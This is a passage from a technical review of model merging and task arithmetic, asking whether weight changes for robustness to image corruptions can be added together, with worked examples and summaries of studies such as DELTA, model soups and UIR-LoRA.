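where $g_t$ is zero for all images outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is zero for all images inside any of the sets. For an image from task $t$, only $g_t$ remains, so the output is the same as if one had added only that task's vector. For an image from none of the tasks, the output is that of the original network. The functions $g_t$ may depend on the weights in any way, so the network doesn't have to be linear.

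For two tasks, one can measure departures from this ideal by counting changed predictions:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} P_{x\sim D_t}\big[\hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) \neq \hat y(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. For example, if adding the satellite vector changes 3% of a model's predictions for digits, and adding the digit vector changes 5% of its predictions for satellite images, the error is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. In CLIP, this error was small near the starting weights and grew when both strengths exceeded 1. The low-error region was larger for linearised models, which fits their higher normalised accuracy.

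Saying that a network is disentangled is close to saying that the arithmetic works, so it doesn't explain why some networks have this property. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to pre-training. When they fine-tuned a small transformer from random weights, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

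For linearised networks, one can say more exactly when two tasks interfere. After fine-tuning on images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output for a new image $x$ is

$$f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, k(x_i, x), \qquad k(x_i,x) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),$$

with coefficients $\beta_i$ that depend on the training. The function $k$, called the *neural tangent kernel*, is large when the outputs for two images respond to the same weights. If it is zero between every satellite image and every digit, a satellite vector can't affect digits at all. The sum can also be zero because its terms cancel, but this is a more delicate arrangement. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained on satellite images and used cars as a comparison, the components of the kernel that encoded the satellite task were much stronger on satellite images than on cars.

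### Training networks so that their vectors add

Linearised networks take about twice as much compute to run. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, avoid this with a method called DELTA. They train a linearised network and an ordinary one side by side from the same pre-trained weights, and train the ordinary network to match the linearised one's activations in the last hidden layer. They compare the activations both with the full task vectors and with each network's task vector scaled by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.

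Both networks also pay a penalty for changing their outputs on a broad set of reference images, which stand in for whatever other tasks one may want to add later. For a linearised network with Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of gradients of all its outputs, the penalty is proportional to

$$\tau^\top G\,\tau, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top J(x_i).$$

This is the average squared change in the output over the $n$ reference images. The full matrix $G$ is far too large to store, so it is approximated for each layer.

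The table gives the summed model's average accuracy, in per cent, for the smallest CLIP model. A plain sum adds all vectors at full strength, without tuning on validation images.

| Fine-tuning | 8 tasks, plain sum | 8 tasks, best strength | 14 tasks, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0 | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Tangent space | 77.4 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| Separate models | 92.8 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

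The plain sum of ordinary vectors does worse than the original model (48.4%), so ordinary task arithmetic depends heavily on choosing the right strength. DELTA removes this dependence and comes within about 4 points of separate models.

Most of the improvement over plain tangent-space training seems to come from the penalty. TAK, an earlier linearised method with a similar penalty, reached 86.1% on the eight tasks. When Sommariva and colleagues left out one ingredient at a time, the version with only the penalty came closest to the full method. They conclude that confining each vector's effect to its own images is the most critical condition for task arithmetic. This supports Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' view that disentanglement matters more than linearity. However, training takes three times as long and uses twice as much memory. The method also requires control over the fine-tuning, so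 it can't use vectors from models that other people have published.

### Merging models found in the wild

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging without such control. They took four open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights and collected 12 published fine-tuned versions of each, trained for purposes that sometimes overlapped or conflicted. They merged random subsets of each model's versions and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

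| Method | 2 versions | 4 versions | 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Simple task arithmetic did better than four newer methods that aim to reduce interference. TIES drops small weight changes and those whose sign differs from the consensus, while Model Stock pulls the average of the versions back towards the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C rebuild the main directions of change in each weight matrix. Task arithmetic combined with another method, Subspace Boosting, matched task arithmetic alone when all 12 versions were merged, but lowered accuracy by 4.52 points when only two were.

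A gain of one point is modest, but only a quarter of the individual versions beat the base model at all. Hitit and colleagues think task arithmetic does well because it effectively averages the vectors and so stays close to the base model, whereas TSV-Merge and Iso-C move the weights much further. When the team instead merged models for mathematics with models for medicine, the merged models lost almost no ability. So clear separation between tasks seems to matter in language models too.

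### Corruptions share their images and labels

Corruptions lack this separation. A satellite image and a handwritten digit differ in content and label, but a foggy frog and a noisy frog show the same animal and need the same label. At low severity, both are also close to the clean photograph. The network probably uses many of the same weights to recognise all three. If so, the kernel between them is large, and a vector trained on one will change the network's outputs on the others.

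Cai and colleagues' results show such effects. Clean accuracy falls as the strength of a signature increases, whereas in a disentangled network it wouldn't change. Their specialists for one corruption also gained or lost accuracy on others. A DELTA-style penalty might not solve the problem, because if the network uses the same weights for clean and foggy frogs, a penalty for changing its output on clean frogs also limits how far training can correct its output on foggy ones.

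Overlap can also be useful. A vector that makes a network robust to one blur may help with another, because the correct label is the same. Similarly, Ilharco and colleagues note that the vector for handwritten digits can improve accuracy on the related task of reading house numbers. Overlap is more likely to do harm when corruptions require opposite changes, as noise and fog seem to.

The angles between signatures only roughly indicate which corruptions will combine well. Vectors at right angles can still interact, as in the two-weight network, and a small angle can mean that two corruptions need the same repair. Signatures for different corruptions are mostly fairly close to right angles. Impulse noise and saturation consistently have the lowest similarity to other corruptions, so they would be the easiest to add to other signatures if right angles were enough. Zoom blur, defocus blur, frost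 and JPEG compression have some of the highest similarities.

Perfect disentanglement wouldn't be desirable for *compound corruptions*, in which one image has two or more corruptions at once. A foggy image with added noise is in neither the set of purely foggy images nor the set of purely noisy ones. By definition, a disentangled network with both vectors would treat it exactly as the standard model does, so the vectors would add no robustness. To protect such an image, both vectors must change the output for the same input.

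## Adding robustness to several corruptions

Adding the signatures for fog and noise to one network can serve two goals. The first is to handle both foggy images and noisy images without anyone having to identify the corruption first. The second is to handle compound corruptions, such as images that are foggy and noisy at once. These goals can conflict, because weights that suit images with both corruptions may be wrong for images with only one.

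### Adding repairs that undo corruptions

The conflict is visible in the two-layer model from the discussion of surgical fine-tuning, where a corruption multiplies the image by a matrix $A$. Changing the first-layer weights from $B$ to $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption, so the patch for it is $B(A^{-1}-I)$.

If corruption $A_1$ comes first and $A_2$ second, the network receives $A_2A_1x$, and the exact repair is $BA_1^{-1}A_2^{-1}$. Adding the two patches to $B$ gives $B(A_1^{-1}+A_2^{-1}-I)$ instead. The difference is

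$$BA_1^{-1}A_2^{-1} - B(A_1^{-1}+A_2^{-1}-I) = B(A_1^{-1}-I)(A_2^{-1}-I).$$

This is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it has the same limits as the original model. The missing term is a product of two corrections, so it is small when both are small.

Suppose a blurry lens leaves the fine detail in an image at 80% of its strength, and camera shake leaves it at 50%. The network has a single weight of 1 on this detail. Undoing the lens blur takes a weight of 1.25, undoing the shake takes 2, and undoing both takes 2.5. The patches are 0.25 and 1, so adding both to the original weight gives 2.25. The table shows the outputs when the correct output is 1.

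| Image | No patch | Lens patch | Shake patch | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Lens blur only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Camera shake only | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Lens blur and shake | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On images with both corruptions, the sum comes within 10% of the right answer and does better than either patch alone. On images with only lens blur, the sum returns 1.8, which is worse than using no patch. Under weight disentanglement, the sum would instead give correct outputs for each corruption alone but no protection against the two together.

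A compromise weight of 1.54 gives outputs of 1.23 under lens blur and 0.77 under shake. A classifier might tolerate errors of that size, but this weight also raises the output for clean images to 1.54.

The missing terms grow quickly when there are many strong corruptions. If six corruptions each halve the fine detail, the exact weight is 64 but the sum of the patches is 7, so the output is only 0.11. If each removes just 10% of the detail, the exact weight is 1.88 and the sum is 1.67, so the output is 0.89.

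### Adding changes that ignore corruptions

A network can also become robust by ignoring the directions in pixel space that a corruption disturbs. This strategy is more plausible for random noise, which no fixed matrix can undo. If $P_1$ is the projection onto the disturbed directions, the network changes $B$ to $B(I-P_1)$, so the patch is $-BP_1$. Adding the patch for a second corruption, with projection $P_2$, gives $B(I-P_1-P_2)$.

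When the two sets of directions are at right angles, $P_1P_2 = 0$, and

$$B(I-P_1-P_2) = B(I-P_1)(I-P_2).$$

The changes then add exactly. One set of weights is right for images with either corruption, both, or neither, so the two goals no longer conflict. This too is only an illustration.

Suppose the first-layer weights are $(1,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$ and a clean image is $(3, 1, 2)$, which gives an output of 3.4. One kind of noise alters only the second coordinate, and another alters only the third. Adding both patches changes the weights to $(1, 0, 0)$, so the output is 3 and neither kind of noise changes it. But the network also loses the information in those two coordinates, and later layers receive 3 instead of the original 3.4.

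Adding patches overcorrects when their directions overlap. If both kinds of noise alter the second coordinate, each patch subtracts 0.2 from that coordinate's weight, which goes from 0.2 to −0.2. The network is then as sensitive to the noise as before, with the sign reversed. If each patch covers a single direction and the two directions are at an angle $\theta$, the summed patches let through a fraction $|\cos\theta|$ of a disturbance along either one, or half of it at 60°. Patches for very similar corruptions may therefore work better at reduced strength.

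A patch that undoes blur and a patch that ignores noise can cancel completely. Suppose the standard network gives fine detail a weight of 1. Undoing a blur that halves the detail adds 1 to that weight, and ignoring noise in the same detail subtracts 1, so adding both patches gives back the standard network.

### Adding four signatures

Cai and colleagues added four signatures, for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast, to a standard VGG-16 for Tiny-ImageNet. They gave each signature its own coefficient, and changing the coefficients changed which corruptions the model handled best. Clean accuracy and robustness to other corruptions fell very little.

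They show the improvements in a chart and don't state the accuracies in their text. They do list the accuracy that each signature gives on its own, which is the natural standard for judging the sum:

| Corruption | Standard model (%) | With its own signature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 23.63 | 47.35 |
| Gaussian blur | 8.82 | 40.75 |
| Fog | 27.59 | 53.51 |
| Contrast | 1.88 | 19.30 |

Cai and colleagues present the experiment as a way to resist compound corruptions, since real images often have more than one corruption. But they describe no test images with more than one, so their evidence only covers coping with any one of several corruptions at a time.

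The choice of signatures also makes the test fairly easy. Two are for blurs and two are for corruptions concentrated at low frequencies. None is for noise, which would probably be a harder test because training on noise can make a network worse at handling fog and low contrast. Even among these four, the different specialities suggest some interference, since without it, using all four at full strength would give every speciality at once.

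Part of any interference may come from the way Cai and colleagues compute signatures. In the earlier example, the standard and robust training runs both make a useful change $u$, the standard run adds a random deviation $a$, and the robust run for corruption $i$ adds $b_i$. Each plain difference is $b_i - a$. Adding four of them to the standard model's movement, $u + a$, gives

$$u + b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 - 3a.$$

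The standard model's random deviation is now three times as large and points the other way. With the projected signatures from that example, $0.2u + b_i - 0.8a$, the result is $1.8u + b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 - 2.2a$. Projection shrinks the unwanted deviation but exaggerates the useful change. This could explain why plain subtraction worked especially badly for combinations, and why projection might help only partly.

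Starting the robust runs from the finished standard model would avoid the problem, because the differences would then contain no $a$. Cai and colleagues tried this starting point for single signatures but don't report sums for it. Another remedy is to add four plain differences at quarter strength, which gives the average of the four robust models. This cancels $a$ exactly but leaves only a quarter of each $b_i$.

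### Averaging four specialists

Daultani and Larochelle (2024) tested such an average in *Consolidating separate degradations model via weights fusion and distillation*. They fine-tuned a clean ResNet-56 separately on JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Because the four specialists started from the same network, averaging their weights is the same as adding a quarter of each task vector to the clean network's weights. Each test image had one of the four corruptions, at a level from none to severe. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

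| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right specialist for each image | 89.4 | 65.3 | 56.2 |
| One network fine-tuned on all four | 88.2 | 63.1 | 54.9 |
| Vote among the four specialists | 70.7 | 46.7 | 35.5 |
| Average of the four specialists' weights | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The averaged network does no better than guessing. Daultani and Larochelle point out that most specialists do badly on corruptions they haven't trained on. For example, the JPEG specialist classified only 44.9% of blurred CIFAR-10 images correctly. But a vote among the same four networks reached 70.7%, so the specialists' weakness can't explain why the averaged network fell to chance. More likely, their weights don't combine when averaged.

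The specialists may not have been linearly connected, or averaging may have shrunk their activations. Daultani and Larochelle don't mention re-estimating the normalisation statistics after averaging, so their result can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that starting from the same trained network is not enough to make robustness add, but it doesn't refute Cai and colleagues, because their patches change only the first five layers. One network trained on all four corruptions came within about two points of the specialists, so capacity wasn't the obstacle.

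Daultani and Larochelle acknowledge that none of their images had several corruptions at once. Tests on single corruptions are also common in newer work. *OptIMerge* (2026) merges pairs of image-restoration models, such as one that removes motion blur and one that removes defocus blur, and tests each merged model on its two tasks separately.

### Training on single corruptions, testing on compounds

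Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained classifiers on images with at most one corruption and tested them on images with two to six. This is the missing kind of test, though they did not add weight differences.

Their six corruptions were low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, rotation by 90° and a swirl, each at a fixed strength. Together with clean images, these made seven training conditions. For the test they chose 160 sequences of corruptions:

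| Corruptions per image | Possible sequences | Sequences tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 4 | 360 | 30 |
| 5 | 720 | 30 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 |

Mason and colleagues used a different network for each of three datasets: a small convolutional network for EMNIST (handwritten characters in 47 classes), a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and an Inception-v3 for FaceScrub (the faces of 388 people). They compared three ways of training.

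In joint training, one network learns from all seven conditions at once. Contrastive training does the same but also pushes the network to give an image similar features under every corruption. If $z_r^{(i)}$ denotes the features of image $i$ under corruption $r$, the added penalty for a pair of corruptions $r$ and $s$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_s^{(i)})/0.15\big)}{\sum_{d}\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_r^{(i)}, z_d^{(k)})/0.15\big)},$$

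where sim is cosine similarity. The penalty falls when two versions of the same image have similar features, and rises when different images do.

The modular approach first trains a network on clean images and freezes it. Each corruption then gets its own module, a small group of extra layers between two layers of the frozen network. The module is meant to turn the features of a corrupted image into those of the clean original. Mason and colleagues choose its position by training a candidate at every possible position for five epochs and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy on that corruption. For a compound corruption, they switch on the modules for all the corruptions present.

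All three methods came close to the accuracy of a clean network on clean images when there was only one corruption. Accuracy fell as the number of corruptions grew:

- With two corruptions, joint and contrastive training did far better than chance, and with three they still did fairly well. So a network can gain some robustness to compounds without ever seeing one.
- With five or six, these two methods rarely beat chance. Many of the images are hard to recognise by then, which accounts for some of the fall.
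- Contrastive training improved only slightly on joint training, most clearly on CIFAR-10.
- The modular approach had the highest average in almost every comparison. The exception was pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where contrastive training did marginally better.

Lost information can't explain all the errors. Inverting the colours and rotating the image are both perfectly reversible, but neither joint nor contrastive training reached the clean network's accuracy on any pair of corruptions.

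### Resisting each corruption is not resisting both

Mason and colleagues also checked whether stable features predict accuracy on compound corruptions. They scored each unit in the layer before the output by how little its activation changes between the single corruptions. On the handwritten characters, this score did not correlate meaningfully with that accuracy.

One unit from a CIFAR-10 network shows how this can happen. For the class it responds to most, its activation was 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 at low contrast and 0.955 under blur, but fell to 0.638 when both corruptions were present. A ReLU could produce this pattern if each corruption used up part of a safety margin and only the two together exceeded it.

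Signatures have the same problem. Each comes from a network that has learned to handle one corruption in otherwise clean images, so the network's training doesn't reward weights that still work when the image has a second corruption.

### Why modules can do more than sums

Modules run one after another, so their effects multiply. Suppose two modules multiply the features by $I + D_1$ and $I + D_2$. Together they give

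$$(I+D_2)(I+D_1) = I + D_1 + D_2 + D_2D_1.$$

Addition in a single layer keeps only the first three terms. In the example of lens blur and camera shake, running both repairs in sequence gives the required weight of $1.25 \times 2 = 2.5$, whereas adding them gives 2.25.

Weight differences can multiply in this way too if they change different layers. If the repair for noise were in layer 1 and the repair for blur in layer 2, adding both would work much like inserting two modules. But Cai and colleagues take every signature from the same first five layers, so the repairs mostly change the same layers.

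The averages make the modular results look more reliable than they are. Mason and colleagues ran three random seeds and chose the one with the "most pedagogical results" for their main comparison. With a different seed, the modular approach did better in some cases, such as five corruptions on CIFAR-10, but substantially worse on FaceScrub.

Most of the variation came from the modules' positions, which may have made little difference to accuracy on single corruptions but had a large effect on compound ones. This also matters for the claim about where networks store robustness, since the layer that looks best for one corruption may be a poor choice when another is present.

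The comparison also favours modules because they have an oracle, which joint and contrastive training don't need. Contrastive and modular training both require clean and corrupted versions of the same image, which are easy to simulate but hard to collect outdoors.

### The order of corruptions

Weight differences can be added in any order, since $\theta + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$ and $\theta + \Delta_2 + \Delta_1$ are the same network. But the order in which corruptions are applied to an image does matter, because blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves the noise sharp.

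For example, the two-pixel network from earlier has weights $(1, -2)$ and returns 0.6 for the clean image $(1.0,\ 0.2)$. Suppose a blur mixes a quarter of each pixel into the other, and a shadow halves the brightness of the left pixel. The patch is $(1.5, -1.5)$ for the blur and $(1, 0)$ for the shadow. Adding both patches to the original weights gives $(3.5, -3.5)$.

| Order | Image received | Exact weights | Output with summed patches |
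|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, then shadow | (0.4, 0.4) | (5, −3.5) | 0 |
| Shadow, then blur | (0.425, 0.275) | (4, −4) | 0.525 |

The summed patches nearly recover the right answer when the corruptions are applied in one order, but return zero in the other. No single choice of coefficients can work for both orders, because they require different weights. The order can't be read directly from an image, so even an oracle that identifies both corruptions may not provide enough information.

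Methods that run in sequence can represent the order of the corruptions, but they can also apply their steps in the wrong order. Mason and colleagues trained a separate network for each corruption to restore the clean image, and chained these networks before a classifier. The chains did poorly with two or three corruptions, largely because they were sensitive to the order in which the networks ran. The modules were also sensitive to order. With more corruptions, though, the chains often beat all three of the main methods.

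How much the order of removal matters depends on the pair of corruptions. *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems* (2024) describes a system that plans which restoration tools to use on an image and in what order. In its trials, removing rain before haze failed less often than the reverse. Removing noise before brightening the image was slightly better than brightening first, and the order made no significant difference for noise and JPEG compression.

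Corruptions in real photographs may be easier to handle than arbitrary sequences of corruptions. *Multi-Agent Image Restoration* (2025) argues that degradation usually follows a fixed order, from the scene to the camera to compression, and that restoration should reverse it. Fog comes before sensor noise, and JPEG compression comes after both. A sum of weight differences would then need to suit only one order for each combination. The sum would still lack the product term for that order, unless one trained another signature on the compound corruption itself. With 19 corruption types there are 171 pairs, so storing a signature for every pair would remove much of the saving that made signatures attractive.

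### Adding weight changes in image restoration

The closest test of addition on compound corruptions comes from networks that clean up images instead of classifying them. In *UIR-LoRA*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) started from a pre-trained image generator and trained ten small weight changes, one for each type of degradation. These are *low-rank adapters*, which save storage by expressing the change to each weight matrix as a product $\Delta W = BA$ of two thin matrices.

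A separate model estimates how closely an image matches each type of degradation and turns the estimates into weights $s_i$ that sum to 1. Each modified layer then computes its original output plus the weighted outputs of the adapters. For a linear layer, this is the same as using the weights

$$W + \sum_i s_i\,\Delta W_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 images that were both blurred and dark, although each adapter had been trained on only one degradation. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). A higher ratio means the restored image is closer to the clean one.

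| Adapters used | Quality (dB) |
|---|---|
| Best match only | 18.04 |
| Two best matches | 18.16 |
| All ten, weighted by match | 18.16 |
| One at random | 10.35 |
| All ten, weighted equally | 9.28 |

Choosing the right adapter matters far more than adding another. Adding a second adapter improves the result by 0.12 dB, or about 3% less squared error. But the weights must sum to 1, so adding the second adapter also weakens the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show how two adapters would perform at full strength. Using all ten adapters gives the same score as using two, which suggests that the other eight received almost no weight.

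*LoRA-IR* (2024) gives a somewhat more favourable result. It also combines low-rank adapters and trains without images that have several corruptions at once. Removing the adapters lowered quality on images with blur and JPEG compression from 25.05 to 24.55 dB. But this compares using adapters with using none, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of combining them.

### Compound corruptions on ImageNet

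*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large test set of compound corruptions, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), to study networks that adapt while in use. CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image in a fixed order and varies the severity of each from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. One corruption fades out as the other grows stronger.

To keep the difficulty steady during these changes, they measured an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for each combination of types and severities, more than 463 million corrupted images in all. They then chose paths along which the network's accuracy stays near 34%, 17% or 2%. A researcher could use these measurements to pick compound corruptions of known difficulty and compare each signature alone with the sum of the two.

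Such an experiment would need new normalisation statistics as a control, because they help with compound corruptions too. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Stored statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Single corruptions, severity 5 | 18.0 | 31.5 |
| CCC, easy | 34.1 | 42.6 |
| CCC, medium | 17.3 | 27.9 |
| CCC, hard | 1.5 | 6.8 |

Single corruptions at severity 5 and the medium level of CCC are about equally hard for the unadapted network. Re-estimating the statistics adds 13.5 points on the single corruptions and 10.6 on CCC, so most of the benefit carries over to compound corruptions. It also doesn't require knowing the order of the corruptions. A sum of signatures would have to exceed 27.9% on the medium level to improve on re-estimation.

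## Model merging and robustness to corruption

Cai and colleagues' patches come from networks trained on corrupted images. Most model-merging studies combine models trained for other purposes, then test the merged model on corrupted images.

A merged model may do better on corrupted images because it combines skills that separate models learned, which is the aim of adding a fog signature to a noise signature. Or it may keep some general robustness that a broadly pretrained model had and that fine-tuning on a narrow task damaged. Only the first explanation would support the idea that robustness to different corruptions can be added together. To tell the two apart, it helps to check which model gets the most weight and whether the merged model beats every model that went into it.

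### Going part of the way back to the pretrained model

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues published in 2022, aims at keeping general robustness. Models such as CLIP cope fairly well with unfamiliar kinds of images, and fine-tuning them on one task tends to reduce this ability. WiSE-FT interpolates between the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

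This is the same as adding the task vector at strength $\alpha$. A common choice is $\alpha = 0.5$.

Averaging the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version can produce a model that is more accurate than either. A model's margin on an image is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, so the model is right when the margin is positive. Suppose the pretrained model has a margin of −1 on a typical image from the new task and +3 on an unusual one, while the fine-tuned model has margins of +3 and −1. If the scores change roughly linearly along the line between the two models' weights, the averaged model has a margin of about +1 on both images. It therefore classifies both correctly, while each original model gets one wrong.

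Model soups, from a second 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues, average $k$ models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different training settings:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i.$$

Averaging keeps what the task vectors have in common. We estimated earlier, from Neyshabur and colleagues' distances, that the task vectors from two fine-tuning runs on the same data share about a third of their squared length. If the rest is random, averaging ten runs divides its squared length by ten, so the shared part makes up about five sixths of the average's squared length. But averaging also shrinks the parts that the task vectors don't share, which are the important ones when the models specialize in different corruptions.

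### Natural shifts and synthetic corruptions

Both methods became known for their gains on natural shifts, in which the test images come from a different source or show objects in a different style. Better accuracy on natural shifts doesn't imply better accuracy on corruptions such as noise or blur. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy on both kinds of shift for vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised accuracy on sketches from 34.43% to 40.11% and on artworks and other renditions from 47.94% to 55.76%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 64.45% to 55.44%.

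A gain on sketches from WiSE-FT or a model soup therefore doesn't show that the method also helps on corrupted images. In one test on corrupted medical images, an equal average of the two models' weights performed poorly, as discussed below under input-dependent merging.

### Mixing models that resist different attacks

The soups that Croce and colleagues made are closer to a combination of skills, because each ingredient learned to resist a different adversarial attack. The attacks differ in how they limit the change $\delta$ to an image:

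- An $\ell_\infty$ attack may change every pixel value, but only slightly. On ImageNet the limit was 4 out of 255 brightness levels.
- An $\ell_2$ attack has a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes.
- An $\ell_1$ attack has a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, so it can alter a few values a lot. The ImageNet limit would allow it to turn 255 of an image's roughly 150,000 values from black to white.

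Adversarial training searches for the most harmful allowed change to each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the attack may make.

Croce and colleagues first trained a model, with weights $\theta_\infty$, against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They then fine-tuned copies of it against the other two attacks, which takes as little as one epoch on ImageNet. They trained another copy for 100 epochs on clean images. Starting from the robust model mattered because adversarial fine-tuning this short doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier.

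A soup is a weighted sum of these four models, with weights that add up to 1. One can rewrite it as task arithmetic around the robust model:

$$\theta = \theta_\infty + w_2\,\tau_2 + w_1\,\tau_1 + w_{\text{clean}}\,\tau_{\text{clean}},$$

where each $\tau$ is the difference between a fine-tuned copy and $\theta_\infty$. The weight on $\theta_\infty$ itself is whatever remains, $1 - w_2 - w_1 - w_{\text{clean}}$.

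On CIFAR-10, changing the weights gradually exchanged one kind of robustness for another, without further training. The best soup correctly classified 42.0% of images under all three attacks, compared with 47.2% for a model trained on all three together. Soups can therefore combine different kinds of robustness, but joint training does this better when the attacks are very different. For the more similar pairs of attacks, soups did about as well as joint training.

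### Weights below 0 and above 1

Sometimes the best soup isn't between its ingredients. Croce and colleagues mixed the $\ell_\infty$ model with the copy fine-tuned against $\ell_2$ attacks,

$$w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to2} = \theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\tau_2,$$

and measured robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On CIFAR-10 the best weight was 0.9, so a small dose of the other model's training helped. On ImageNet it was above 1, which means *subtracting* some of the $\ell_2$ vector. With $w = 1.2$, for example, the soup is $\theta_\infty - 0.2\,\tau_2$.

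The same thing happened on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, where the correct answer is the shape. All the best soups gave the clean-trained model a weight of −0.4, the lowest value tried, so an even lower weight might have worked better. Croce and colleagues suspect that ordinary training makes a model rely on texture, and that subtracting the clean-trained model shifts the emphasis to shape.

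### Soups on ImageNet-C

Croce and colleagues searched for good soups for ordinary distribution shifts by trying weights from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, which gave more than 450 combinations. They used 1,000 labelled images from each dataset to choose the best combination, either for all datasets together or for each one separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-A contains photographs that many classifiers mislabel, and ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions.

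| Model | Clean | V2 | A | R | Sketches | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64 | 71.42 | 28.03 | 47.94 | 34.43 | 64.45 |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) | 76.88 | 64.81 | 12.35 | 55.76 | 40.11 | 55.44 |
| AdvProp | 83.39 | 73.17 | 34.81 | 53.04 | 39.25 | 70.39 |
| Four ingredients, outputs averaged | 81.31 | 70.21 | 23.13 | 54.82 | 39.51 | 68.17 |
| One soup for all datasets | 82.49 | 71.99 | 34.31 | 53.84 | 39.84 | 66.82 |
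| Separate soup for each dataset | 82.29 | 71.95 | 38.27 | 56.39 | 40.73 | 69.34 |

The separate soup for ImageNet-C beats ordinary training by 4.9 points, although none of its ingredient models was trained for the benchmark's corruptions. The 82.29% in the last row belongs to the soup chosen for clean images, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy the ImageNet-C soup loses. The single soup gains 2.4 points and loses almost no clean accuracy. AdvProp, which trains one network on clean and adversarial images together, beats both soups on ImageNet-C.

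The single soup's gain depends a good deal on luck in the selection. The runner-up had practically the same average over all datasets but scored 68.75% on ImageNet-C, almost 2 points more than the winner. Training the ingredients against adversarial attacks half as strong also helped slightly, with the single soup reaching 69.06% on ImageNet-C.

Some of the 4.9-point gain may not come from mixing. The clean-trained ingredient began as an adversarially robust model, which might make it more robust than an ordinary classifier even without the other ingredients. The best soups beat every ingredient on the 1,000 images used for selection, which suggests that mixing contributes something, but picking the best of hundreds of soups on those images slightly inflates its score. Stored normalisation statistics can't explain the gain, because vision transformers don't have them.

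### Which ingredients help with which corruption

The weights of the best soups help show where their robustness comes from. For ImageNet-C as a whole, the clean-trained model had a weight of 0.8 or 1, and the adversarially trained models contributed less. As severity increased, the best soups shifted weight from the clean-trained model to the $\ell_1$ model for pixelation and to the $\ell_\infty$ model for JPEG compression.

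I think these two cases correspond to the two explanations of why merging helps. The $\ell_\infty$ model is the shared starting point, so the soup for JPEG compression moves back towards it, much as WiSE-FT moves back towards a pretrained model. The $\ell_1$ model gained its robustness in its own fine-tuning run, so the soup for pixelation adds robustness that the starting point didn't have. This is robustness to sparse attacks, which happens to help with pixelation too.

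So different corruptions and severities need different weights, as with Cai and colleagues' signatures. Croce and colleagues expect a separate soup for each corruption type and severity to do even better. They found that about 100 labelled images are enough to choose a soup, so covering 15 types at five severities would take about 7,500 images. The system would again need an oracle to pick the right soup.

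### Choosing the weight for each image

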